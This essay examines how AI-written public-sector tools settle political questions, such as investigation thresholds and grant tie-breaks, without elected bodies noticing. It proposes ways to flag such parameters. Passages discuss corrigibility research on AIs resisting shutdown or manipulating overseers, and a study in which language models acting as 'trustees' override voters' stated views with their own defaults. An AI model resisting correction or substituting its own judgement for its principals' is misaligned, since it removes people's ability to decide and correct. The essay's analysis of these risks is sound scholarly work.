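Low wages, apartheid and a government that had cancelled the 1970 election kept people in Lesotho poor. A development agency could do little about these causes, but it could supply seeds. The planners had an agricultural programme to offer, and they described Lesotho as a country that needed one, though Ferguson did not accuse them of a plot. The farming side failed, but the project left a new road and new government offices in a region where the ruling party had been weak.

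If a council asks its AI to find the claimants most likely to make mistakes, the tool will produce a list of claimants. That list can't show that the form is too hard to read, even if that is why most of them filled it in wrong.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Hatipoğlu also discusses, made a political choice about who must prove a debt look like simple arithmetic. Officials took people's annual income from tax records and, where they had no better data, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If she couldn't produce her old payslips, the government could demand money back. Normally a government has to show that a person owes it money. Averaging left her to disprove the debt, and nobody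 had to defend that change in parliament. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

### What each process leaves behind

These accounts overlap, but we can separate four processes and ask what an outsider would find in a tool after each.

| Process | What happens | Sign in an AI-built tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation to experts | A body outside open politics takes over the choice | Only the data team or supplier can change the setting, and no vote or ministerial order mentions it |
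| Translation into numbers | A judgement about people becomes a value in a formula | The documents defend the value by accuracy or convention and don't describe its effect on anyone |
| Loss of authorship | Nobody knows who made the choice | The records contain no name, date or reason, and the value matches a software default or the AI's first draft |
| Blame avoidance | Officials use the tool to escape responsibility | Officials claim credit for the savings but say the algorithm made the unpopular decisions |

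None of these signs proves wrongdoing. A hospital should let only qualified staff change a scanner's settings, and plenty of harmless parameter values have no recorded author. The signs are useful mainly when the parameter is also politically salient.

The police face search is a case of relocation, because a chief constable sets the threshold and knows what it does. Loss of authorship is different, and AI makes it much more common. In scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, the standard function for sorting cases into two classes uses a cut-off of 0.5 unless the programmer changes it. If an AI writes code that uses this default, the code gives a missed error the same weight as a needless investigation. The threshold isn't written in that code, so a councillor who searched for it there wouldn't find it.

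Even before software, so many people contributed to decisions in large organisations that nobody seemed responsible for them. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named this "the problem of many hands". When an AI writes the tool, responsibility can also be unclear with very few people involved. An official can ask for a program and get one that works, although nobody has thought about the cut-off.

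Blame avoidance requires someone who knows that a decision could bring blame. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. The American government's argument that ChatGPT had sorted the humanities grants is an example of blame avoidance, though the judge rejected the argument.

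### Does the public see politics in an algorithm?

Blaming the tool works only if people accept the excuse. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had done it than when a person had, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

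Public officials may not get the same benefit. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers*, told representative samples of Americans about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. Contrary to their expectations, the advice did not affect how much people blamed the judge for a bad outcome, and advice from an algorithm had no more effect than advice from other sources. The difference may be that a judge is a visible person with a clear duty to decide. If so, an algorithm would deflect more blame from an agency in which nobody can tell who decided, but neither set of experiments tested that.

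In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about managers or algorithms making decisions at work. For tasks like scheduling, people rated the two about equally fair, citing the manager's authority and the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity. For hiring and evaluating staff, they rated the algorithm less fair than the manager. So people associate algorithms with neutrality, at least when the task already looks mechanical.

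In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people to judge openly political decisions made by politicians, by an AI, or by both together. People tended to see decisions made by an AI alone as illegitimate. They considered politicians working with an AI less open to citizens' influence than politicians alone, but rated the two about the same on the decision process and its results. This is somewhat worrying for anyone concerned about hidden parameters, because with most real tools a politician or official is nominally in charge.

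None of these experiments measured whether people consider a threshold or a weight a political choice. They show how people react when they know an algorithm was involved, but the claimants in most of the cases above learned very little about the software.

### The case for writing trade-offs down

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination can be harder to detect in a person's decisions than in an algorithm's. This is nearly the opposite of what critics of technocracy often assume, which is that a formula hides politics better than a person does. A manager who rejects a job applicant can invent a reason, or sincerely believe a false one. Nobody can rerun her decision with only the applicant's sex changed. Lawyers have to infer her motives from her past decisions, and she may have made too few for that.

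An investigator can rerun an algorithm's decision any number of times. Kleinberg and his co-authors distinguish the program that scores people from the program that trains it. The scoring program may be too complicated to explain, but the people who built the training program had to choose which outcome to predict, which facts to supply, and how to train on them. If the organisation keeps records, an investigator can examine each choice, change it and measure the difference. Kleinberg and his co-authors conclude that using algorithms "highlights, and makes transparent, central tradeoffs among competing values".

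Two earlier cases support them. The researchers who found racial bias in the American hospital's software could train new versions with different labels, which no one could have done with the hospital's doctors. The bias of Amsterdam's caseworkers was discovered because the city wanted to compare them with a model.

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges*, think it will be uncomfortable to be as open about values as machine learning requires. A machine-learning system needs a quantity to maximise, so a government that wants to use one has to state its aims and give each a weight. Politicians usually avoid this. They can, for example, pass a law to protect both taxpayers and claimants without saying how much weight each should get. Coyle and Weller expect that governments may have to hold public debates about such weights, and that technical explanations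 will often work only if the organisation using the system is trustworthy and accountable.

Vagueness can be useful, though. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by Cass Sunstein, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, argues that people who disagree about principles can often agree on a result. A left-wing councillor may support a dozen inspectors because she wants accurate payments, and a right-wing one because he wants savings. If the AI requires them to agree on the exact harm of a needless visit, they may end up with no inspectors. A council could reasonably debate whether to make 2,000 visits or 500 without ever specifying how harmful each error is.

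Even where precision helps, writing a trade-off down doesn't expose it to anyone in particular. The public benefits only under three conditions:

- **Access.** Outsiders need the settings, the data or a way to run the tool. The police kept the face-search threshold secret, so a precise number did little for public debate.
- **Expertise.** Someone must be able to work out what a setting does. Allegheny County published its methods, but it took trained auditors to analyse what its design choices could mean for families.
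- **A forum.** People who object need somewhere to take the objection, and somebody there must be able to change the setting. Amsterdam's Participation Council saw the plans and opposed them, but the city could ignore it.

Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that much of this will not happen by itself, so they want rules that require organisations to store what an investigator would need.

Their argument is weaker when a language model judges each household directly, because there is no objective function to read. The council can still rerun the model on invented households, which it can't do with a caseworker, but it will learn only about the differences it thought to test.

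### Handing over a choice on purpose

Democracies deliberately leave many political choices to experts. Holst and Molander point to central banks, regulators, audit agencies and advisory committees, and argue that a democracy has to balance the gains from expertise against the losses to public deliberation. The best-developed argument for delegation concerns central banks, and it doesn't depend on economists having better values than voters.

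Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at every moment than by keeping a promise. In a simple version by Barro and Gordon (1983), the government wants to minimise

π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is how much the government values the extra jobs that surprise inflation creates. Whatever people expect, the government does best by setting π = b. But people can work this out, so they expect b. The surprise disappears, and the country gets inflation without extra jobs, at a cost of b²/2. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would bring the cost down to zero. Giving the decision to an independent bank is one way to make the promise believable.

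In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. Sceptics reply that a country whose voters hate inflation may choose both an independent bank and low inflation, so independence may explain less of the low inflation than it appears to.

Britain openly delegated control of interest rates to the Bank of England in 1997, and Parliament put the arrangement into law the next year. The Treasury sets the inflation target, now 2%. If inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. The Treasury can take control back in an extreme emergency, with Parliament's approval. The Bank's choices still help some people and hurt others, since a rate rise is good for savers and bad for people with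 mortgages. But because the delegation is public, people who object can see who is responsible and which law they would need to change.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed that legislatures should delegate to independent agencies only when the goal can be stated clearly, society's preferences are fairly settled, and politicians have trouble keeping their promises. The agency also shouldn't make big choices about values or about who gets what. The council's threshold meets these conditions poorly, because parties disagree about how much trouble an honest claimant should put up with, the council has no obvious problem keeping its word, and the threshold mainly affects who gets investigated. The council would still be entitled to let its data team set the threshold, but it couldn't justify this with the argument for independent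 central banks.

Openly delegating a decision doesn't keep politics out of it permanently. Onoda (2023) argues in *Rationing drugs in England and France* that a "depoliticised" regulator can become a source of politicisation. England's drug regulator, NICE, judges whether medicines are worth their price. For about two decades it normally accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Patients and newspapers attacked its refusals, and in 2010 the government set up a separate fund for cancer drugs that NICE had not approved. In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States.

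There were good arguments against both decisions. Claxton and colleagues (2015) had estimated that the health service could gain a year of healthy life elsewhere for about £13,000, so funding a drug at £30,000 per healthy year might deprive other patients of more than two healthy years for each one it provided. People could make that argument because NICE had published its range and everyone knew who applied it.

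A council that asks for a tool delegates only some of the details it leaves out, though an engineer might say it delegates all of them. The councillors would have been happy to leave the date format to someone else if they had thought of it, but they can't have considered whether to give away a decision they didn't know existed. If an AI leaves the threshold at 0.5 and nobody mentions it, the council hasn't told anyone to decide how many honest claimants to investigate, and it has no reason to ask for a letter explaining the result.

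## Why an obedient AI can still take the decision

An AI doesn't have to disobey anyone to settle a political question. The council's AI could follow every instruction, answer every question honestly and accept every correction, and still decide how many honest claimants get a visit. The argument has six steps:

1. The council asks for a tool that picks claims to investigate, and its instruction leaves the threshold open.
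2. The AI can't build the tool without a threshold, so it has to choose one in order to obey.
3. It chooses 0.5, which is consistent with everything the council wrote.
4. The councillors like the results and approve the tool without learning that it has a threshold.
5. The threshold affects whom the inspectors visit, and those people never gave the AI any instructions.
6. A question on which the parties disagree now has an answer, and nobody entitled to answer it has considered it.

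The argument doesn't assume that 0.5 is a bad choice. The council might have picked the same number after a long debate.

One objection to the fourth step is that anyone who approves a tool approves everything in it. That is a reasonable rule about blame, and Judge McMahon gave a similar answer when the American government tried to blame ChatGPT for its choice of grants. But a minister can be held responsible for a clerk's mistake she never heard about. Voters could fairly punish the councillors for the threshold, even though the councillors never had a chance to argue about it.

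### What corrigibility was meant to solve

AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its principals, the people or bodies whose instructions it follows. The term comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, who worried that an AI might resist these interventions. An AI that maximises a formula will usually score worse on it if its programmers switch the AI off or rewrite the formula, so it has a reason to stop them.

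Soares and his co-authors wanted an AI that would tolerate correction and would not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair its safety mechanisms, or at least report that they had broken, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changed itself. They examined an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI expects a higher score from working than from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button, and if it expects the reverse, it will try to get someone to press it. They tried to remove both incentives by adjusting the scores to make the AI indifferent, but they found problems with the versions they tried and left the question open.

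The council's AI could meet all these requirements. It isn't trying to protect the 0.5 and would change it to 0.2 immediately if a councillor asked. The duty to report broken safety mechanisms comes closest to helping, but no safety mechanism is broken here. An AI that is indifferent to correction also has no particular reason to tell people things that would lead them to correct it.

Somebody has to notice a problem before it can be corrected, and the correction applies only from then on. If a councillor finds the threshold after a year, the AI can change it at once, but the inspectors will already have made a year of visits based on it.

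### What an official wants and what an official may decide

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. An AI that follows one of these perfectly can still go against another. Gabriel also argues that, because people disagree about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different views could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in.

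Much of the work on making AI helpful tries to get it to do what a person wants, even when that differs from what she typed. In government, an official may also want something that he isn't entitled to decide for the public. Suppose the head of the benefits office wants a threshold of 0.2 because he thinks most claimants are cheats. An AI that works this out from his emails and sets the threshold at 0.2 has done what he wants. But if the council never authorized him to choose the threshold, the AI has helped him exceed his authority.

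### Civil servants fill gaps too

Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the everyday decisions of teachers, police officers and welfare workers add up to public policy, regardless of what is written in law. If democracies can accept that, it may seem odd to object when an AI's decisions do the same.

The objection shows that filling a gap isn't wrong in itself. But a caseworker who is too strict affects only her own files, her colleagues may disagree with her, and a claimant can ask for her reasons. The AI is more like a civil servant who sets one rule for every claim in the town and tells nobody. Most councillors would be angry with him, even if they liked the rule.

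Officials could ask the AI to list every choice it made with almost no effort, and an official who never asks deserves some of the blame. But Fox, who used ChatGPT to sort the humanities grants, could have asked how it interpreted DEI and apparently didn't think to. People who don't know that a tool has a threshold won't ask about it by name, and a request for every choice could produce hundreds of lines. The AI may also leave out a setting it never wrote down, such as a library's default cut-off.

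### Could a cleverer AI guess the right setting?

A more capable AI might infer what the council would have chosen. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, supports the general idea by showing that a robot that infers people's preferences can serve them better than one that follows their imperfect orders literally. The advantage can shrink or disappear if the robot is wrong about what those people care about.

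However, a council may have no preference to infer. Suppose three parties with equal numbers of seats rank three plans.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 500 visits | 2,000 visits | 2,000 letters |
| Party B | 2,000 visits | 2,000 letters | 500 visits |
| Party C | 2,000 letters | 500 visits | 2,000 visits |

Parties A and C prefer 500 visits to 2,000 visits. Parties A and B prefer 2,000 visits to letters, and parties B and C prefer letters to 500 visits. Each plan therefore loses to one of the others, and the winner depends on the order in which the council votes. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Even an AI that knew every councillor's preferences could not find a plan that a majority prefers to both of the others, so it would have to choose a voting procedure for them.

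Where a majority view exists, the AI might predict it correctly. But councillors sometimes change their minds when they debate a plan and learn what it involves, and a prediction made beforehand leaves out that debate.

### Models as delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles in four language models, and provides some evidence about what models do when they try to judge what is good for people.

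The researchers used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters, each with a short biography. They chose ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage, stricter abortion law, more immigration and free housing for homeless people. They also chose five policies on which they believed experts largely agreed, such as vaccination, fluoride in water and low tariffs. For each policy statement, they wrote an opposite version in case the wording affected the answers.

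The researchers first asked each model, without mentioning a voter, whether each policy would benefit society. This gave the model's default position, which leaned liberal on the contested policies. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for that voter in the short and long term, and a formula combined the scores into a vote. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's default when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

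| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. The trustees also moved towards the experts on most of the other policies. Republicans' agreement with the expert position rose from 68% to 87%, which people who trust the experts will count as a benefit.

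One of the invented voters, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her family. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave the pension 90 out of 100 for her long-term good and the alternative 40. It counted her money worries among her interests but apparently not her belief in self-reliance. Margaret and many real voters might reasonably disagree with that choice.

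The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody knows whether the delegates predicted real voters correctly, and the 19% figure for Republicans may partly reflect a stereotype. The models are now several generations old. Their defaults were also less firm than the word suggests, since GPT-4o mini supported both using race and gender in hiring and ignoring them. Its trustee votes moved towards its defaults only on the original statements, not on the opposite ones, so it may have scored most proposals as good for people. The other three models' votes moved towards their defaults with both wordings.

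The results count against relying on a more capable AI to guess correctly. The larger model from each company moved further towards its default than the smaller one, though the two Claude models differed by only two points on contested policies. If the council's AI picks the threshold it judges best for the town, it is acting as a trustee, and its choice may depend more on its training than on the town.

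### Is it interference to ask?

An AI that keeps raising political questions could itself be interfering, because it influences a debate when it decides what to mention. If it told the council about the threshold but not about the prediction target, the parties would argue about how many people to visit and might never discuss what counts as an error. An official who only wanted a working program might also feel lectured.

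But the AI also influences the result if it stays silent, and then the council can't respond. If it mentions the threshold, the councillors can change it, keep it or tell the AI not to raise such things again. The worry would be much stronger if the AI refused to work until the council had voted, or argued for its own preferred number.

### One answer for many governments

If 300 councils hire 300 engineers, some will choose a setting of 0.2 and others 0.5, and a councillor can find out why the next town visits so many more people. If all 300 councils use the same language model, they may get the same setting, and councillors would then have no such difference to ask about. Suppose each council has the 10,000 claims of the earlier example and enough inspectors. If the supplier updates the model and the setting changes from 0.5 to 0.2, inspectors across the 300 councils will visit 315,000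 more honest claimants and find 135,000 more errors. This can happen without a vote in any council, and the supplier may not know about it.

Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move towards trustee-like AI could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models. They also mention the risk of "algorithmic monoculture", in which several organisations adopt the same algorithm. In a 2021 mathematical model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, this can make the organisations' decisions worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would have used alone.

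Uniformity has advantages. Claimants in different towns get the same treatment, and a single correction can reach everyone. A national parliament could decide that these advantages matter more than local choice, but then parliament should set the threshold.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI updated its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use their own judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but stay true to what people intend and remain under human control. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully follow the document.

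The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to requiring what the council needs. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which someone wants help comparing job offers. The model may assume that she still cares about predictable hours, which she mentioned before, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

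In the job example, however, the person who sees the assumption will also live with the result, whereas the council's claimants don't see the conversation. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) had told the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. By that test, a model has little reason to ask if it is confident the official doesn't care about the threshold.

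Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on 22 January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also asks Claude to respect users' decisions about things "within their own life and purview". A threshold for 10,000 other people's claims isn't part of an official's own life, and whether it is within his purview depends on local rules that Claude may never have seen.

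Infobae reports that OpenAI wants its models to approach contested political questions objectively and not to assume that a user wants a political slant based on guesses about what she would like to hear. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed on such questions and usually to keep its political opinions to itself. These rules work fairly well for an essay on welfare, which can present both sides, but they are less useful for a program, which has to run with one threshold.

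Anthropic also asks Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by looking at the process and at how accountable and open those involved are. But this test is mainly meant for cases like coups and rigged elections, and a council that never noticed a threshold isn't seizing power.

Both companies also rank the people who give their models instructions. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic similarly gives businesses that build on Claude somewhat more trust than users by default. That order makes sense for an airline's chatbot, but if a software firm builds the benefits tool, the firm's instructions will usually take priority over those of the town's elected councillor who uses it.

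## Deciding which parameters to flag

Before the council's AI can leave a political choice to the councillors, it has to tell them the choice exists. A flag is a notice that names the choice, lists the options and explains what each would change. The AI can't flag every parameter that involves some value judgement, because the councillors would hurry through a list of hundreds. CovidSim, the epidemic model that helped turn British policy towards suppressing Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, has 940 parameters.

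### Five questions

An AI could instead ask five questions about each parameter. The questions combine ideas from law and model auditing, and are not an established standard.

1. Has a law or an authorised body already fixed the setting?
2. Does anyone's outcome change across the defensible range, meaning the settings that informed people could justify for the task?
3. Who gains and who loses?
4. Do people dispute the matter, or would those affected dispute it if they knew?
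5. Can anyone reverse the decision later?

The AI can often answer the first two questions by reading the rules and rerunning the program, and the answers should rule out most of the parameters on a long list. The last question mainly affects when the AI raises a setting with the council. If the council can undo the setting next month with little effort or harm, the AI can choose it and mention the choice in its report. Otherwise, the AI should ask before anyone uses the tool.

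The closest precedent is a seven-step method for finding value-laden assumptions in environmental forecasts, published by PBL, the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency. Analysts list the assumptions, and a group that may include outsiders estimates how much each one influences the result. The group then scores the influential ones on criteria such as how many alternatives were available and whether stakeholders would have assumed the same thing. Where the weakest assumptions most affect the result, analysts can rerun the forecast with alternatives.

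Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, tested an early version of the method on two indicators from an official Dutch report. Experts reduced 23 assumptions to seven key ones for one indicator, and 24 to four for the other. One weak link was the assumption that a change in the length of the growing season was a relevant indicator. The test suggested that the results can depend on who is in the group. The Dutch criteria don't cover who loses or whether anyone can undo the decision. This omission matters more for a tool that allocates money than for a forecast.

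### Ten thousand home-repair grants

Suppose a council offers 10,000 home-repair grants and 25,000 households apply. The AI's tool gives households points for low income and for poor housing condition, and those with the most points get grants. The AI finds three settings that nobody has specified.

The tool can count income before or after housing costs, and this choice changes 2,400 of the recipients. When households tie for the last grants, it can favour the oldest houses or the earliest applications, and that choice changes 150 recipients. The third setting is the random seed, the starting number for the random-number generator that the tool uses to estimate missing details on a few forms. A different seed changes 12 recipients.

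If the AI flagged only settings that changed at least 5% of the recipients, it would flag only the income definition. But that threshold doesn't account for who the 150 are. Suppose they all come from the 500 households that applied on paper, because the office takes a week to enter paper forms and so counts those applications as late.

| Applied | Households | Grants if the oldest houses win ties | Grants if the earliest applications win ties |
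|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 500 | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Online | 24,500 | 9,800 (40%) | 9,950 (40.6%) |

The tie-break hardly affects online applicants, but it takes away three-quarters of the paper applicants' grants. Many paper applicants are probably old or poor, and they would be furious if they knew. The AI should flag the tie-break.

A parameter with a large effect doesn't need a flag if the law already settles it. If housing law defines income as income after housing costs, the AI should follow the law, and the council has nothing to decide, even though 2,400 grants depend on the definition. If the law doesn't define income, the choice is plainly political, because counting income before housing costs helps pensioners who have paid off their mortgages, while counting it afterwards helps younger families who haven't.

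Random seeds are not a political issue. The 12 households that lose out might all live in one village, but another seed would produce losers elsewhere, whereas the tie-break hurts paper applicants every time. The AI can distinguish these effects by trying several seeds. It should still fix the seed in advance and record it, because an official who tried a hundred seeds could pick one that gave a roof to his cousin.

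The council can change all three settings before next year's round, but it can't easily take back a grant that has already paid for a roof. The AI should therefore flag the income definition and the tie-break before the council awards any grants.

### Measuring which parameters move the result

Changing one setting at a time, as in the grant example, can mislead when settings interact. Variance-based sensitivity analysis changes them all together and then works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each one. For a parameter X_i and a result Y, it calculates

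S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Y could be the number of grants that go to pensioners. The method treats each parameter's setting as a random draw from its defensible range. E[Y | X_i] is the average result when X_i is fixed at one setting and the other parameters vary. If that average changes a lot as X_i changes, X_i explains much of the variance in Y, and S_i is close to 1. If the average doesn't change, S_i is 0.

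Suppose two settings are open, each with two equally likely options, and pensioners get these numbers of grants:

| | House over 30 years old | House over 50 years old |
|---|---|---|
| Income before housing costs | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Income after housing costs | 3,000 | 3,200 |

The variance of the four results is 260,000. Pensioners get an average of 4,100 grants across the two age limits with one income definition and 3,100 with the other. The variance of those two averages is 250,000, so the income definition has an S_i of 250,000/260,000, or 0.96. The same calculation gives an S_i of 0.04 for the age limit.

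Now suppose that pensioners get 4,000 grants in the top left and bottom right cells and 3,000 in the other two. The average is 3,500 for every setting of either parameter, so both have an S_i of 0, although together they determine who gets 1,000 grants. The S_i values add up to 0 instead of 1, which is a sign that the parameters interact. A related measure, the total-effect index, includes a parameter's interactions and is 1 for both parameters here.

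Researchers later applied this method to CovidSim. They selected 60 of its 940 parameters with advice from the model's developers at Imperial College London. Many of the others, such as most of those for vaccines, weren't in use. The researchers used exploratory runs to narrow the 60 to 19, then ran the model 3,000 times in each of two scenarios. Three of the 19 accounted for about half the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. These were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on people's contacts, and the delay before sick people isolated.

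Cutting 940 parameters to three is impressive, and an AI could do something similar for the council. But a large S_i doesn't make a parameter political. For example, the time an infected person takes to become infectious is a fact about the virus, not something a parliament can decide.

The analysis also gave no S_i to some of the most political numbers in the model, the weekly counts of new intensive-care patients that would trigger closing and reopening schools. One scenario closed schools above 60 and reopened them below 15, while the other used 400 and 300. The researchers kept these triggers fixed within each scenario, which was reasonable because they were studying uncertainty about the other inputs. They found that the results were very sensitive to the choice of scenario, though the scenarios also differed in how contagious they assumed the virus to be. Because Y was the number of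 deaths, the analysis didn't count lost schooling.

The council would face the same problem with its grants. If Y is the number of grants to pensioners, the analysis could miss the harm to people who apply on paper. Somebody has to choose which results to measure, because the formula doesn't specify them.

### Asking what the model leaves out

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, propose a broader check called sensitivity auditing. The title refers to a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is using Latin to confuse him, and they think people sometimes use mathematical models the same way. Their seven rules tell auditors to:

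- watch for models that obscure an issue instead of explaining it
- hunt for assumptions
- check whether anyone has played uncertainty down or up
- find the sensitive assumptions before critics do
- be transparent
- make sure the model answers the right question
- test all the assumptions together

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) adds that auditors should ask what the modellers "assumed out". The repair grants go to homeowners, so tenants with leaking roofs can't apply. A sensitivity analysis could vary every number in the tool without revealing this, because no parameter represents those tenants, but an auditor who talked to them would quickly find out.

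Saltelli and colleagues describe a case in which a Dutch ministry asked a public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical link between them were causal. The institute calculated about half a case a year, compared with 110 cases in total. Other researchers then found 35 assumptions behind that figure, some of them unstated. Experts ranked the assumption of causation as the most influential. The assumptions they considered most problematic were hidden in numbers that the institute had taken from other fields, so varying only the institute's own calculations would not have revealed them.

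Auditing can also challenge the range of settings assumed in a sensitivity analysis. Modellers of a proposed American nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain assumed that water would seep down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Then scientists found traces of atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which suggested that some water had moved at around three metres a year, about 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers would have got the wrong answer however carefully they varied the rate within their range.

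Auditing also has weaknesses. It doesn't produce a number the AI can use to decide which of 400 settings to flag, and it depends on inviting the right people, which takes time that a council may not have if its AI can build a tool in an afternoon. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge that auditors, too, can frame a question badly. As a reasonable compromise, the council could have the AI run the sensitivity analysis on every tool and audit only those that affect many people or can do serious harm.

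### How American law separates big decisions from small ones

Governments already have rules for deciding which decisions deserve more attention. The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), which dates from 1993 and has changed several times since, sends "significant" federal regulations to a central office for review. A regulation is significant if it may do any of the following:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm things such as jobs, health, the environment or local communities
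- conflict with another agency's work
- materially change the cost of benefits, grants or loans, or the rights of the people who receive them
- raise new legal or policy issues

The invented council shows why it is wise that only one of these tests uses a number. If each repair grant is worth €5,000, the income definition moves €12 million and the tie-break €750,000. A test that looked only at money and used the American figure would miss both. The test about recipients' rights is much closer to what the paper applicants need. But the order excludes rules that concern only an agency's organisation and management, and agencies often treat buying software as internal management, so the test may never be applied to a tool's settings.

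American law also distinguishes binding rules from guidance. Agencies must usually publish a proposed binding rule, invite comments and explain their final decision, but they can interpret an existing rule without doing so. In *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a number can count as an interpretation.

Patrick Hoctor kept lions, tigers and ligers on a farm in Indiana. He built a six-foot fence around the compound at the suggestion of a government vet. The following year, the Department of Agriculture sent its inspectors an internal memo requiring eight feet, and it eventually penalised Hoctor because his fence was too short. The department claimed it was only interpreting its published rule that animal housing must be structurally sound, and its lawyer argued that a six-foot fence has no structural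 strength between six feet and eight.

Chief Judge Richard Posner disagreed. He argued that nobody can reason from the need to contain a tiger to a fence of eight feet instead of seven and a half or nine. He called this kind of choice arbitrary, meaning that the number could easily have been different without defeating the rule's purpose, not that it was unreasonable. Such choices are a job for legislators, so an agency must listen to the public before making one. The number mattered to animal dealers because some would have to replace their fences with higher ones.

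Posner's reasoning fits the council's threshold fairly well. If the law only requires inspectors to check risky claims, nobody can deduce 0.5 from it, and the people they visit have good reason to care about the number. Posner also allowed exceptions. A number can be an interpretation of the law if it comes from an established technical standard, such as the medical criteria for reading X-rays of miners' lungs, or if it works as a rule of thumb that people may rebut. On that view, a threshold that staff can easily depart from needs less public debate than one that binds them.

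A council can't apply the ruling to every number in a program, though, because public consultation can take years, as Posner noted. The law is also too imprecise to copy into software. Gersen (2007), in *Legislative Rules Revisited*, calls the distinction between rules that need this procedure and rules that don't one of the most confusing in administrative law. Guidance can also be important without being binding, and the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) has a category of "significant" guidance with its own $100 million test.

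### What happens when people get too many warnings

The best evidence about excessive flagging comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the hospital system. One medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found that 92% were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

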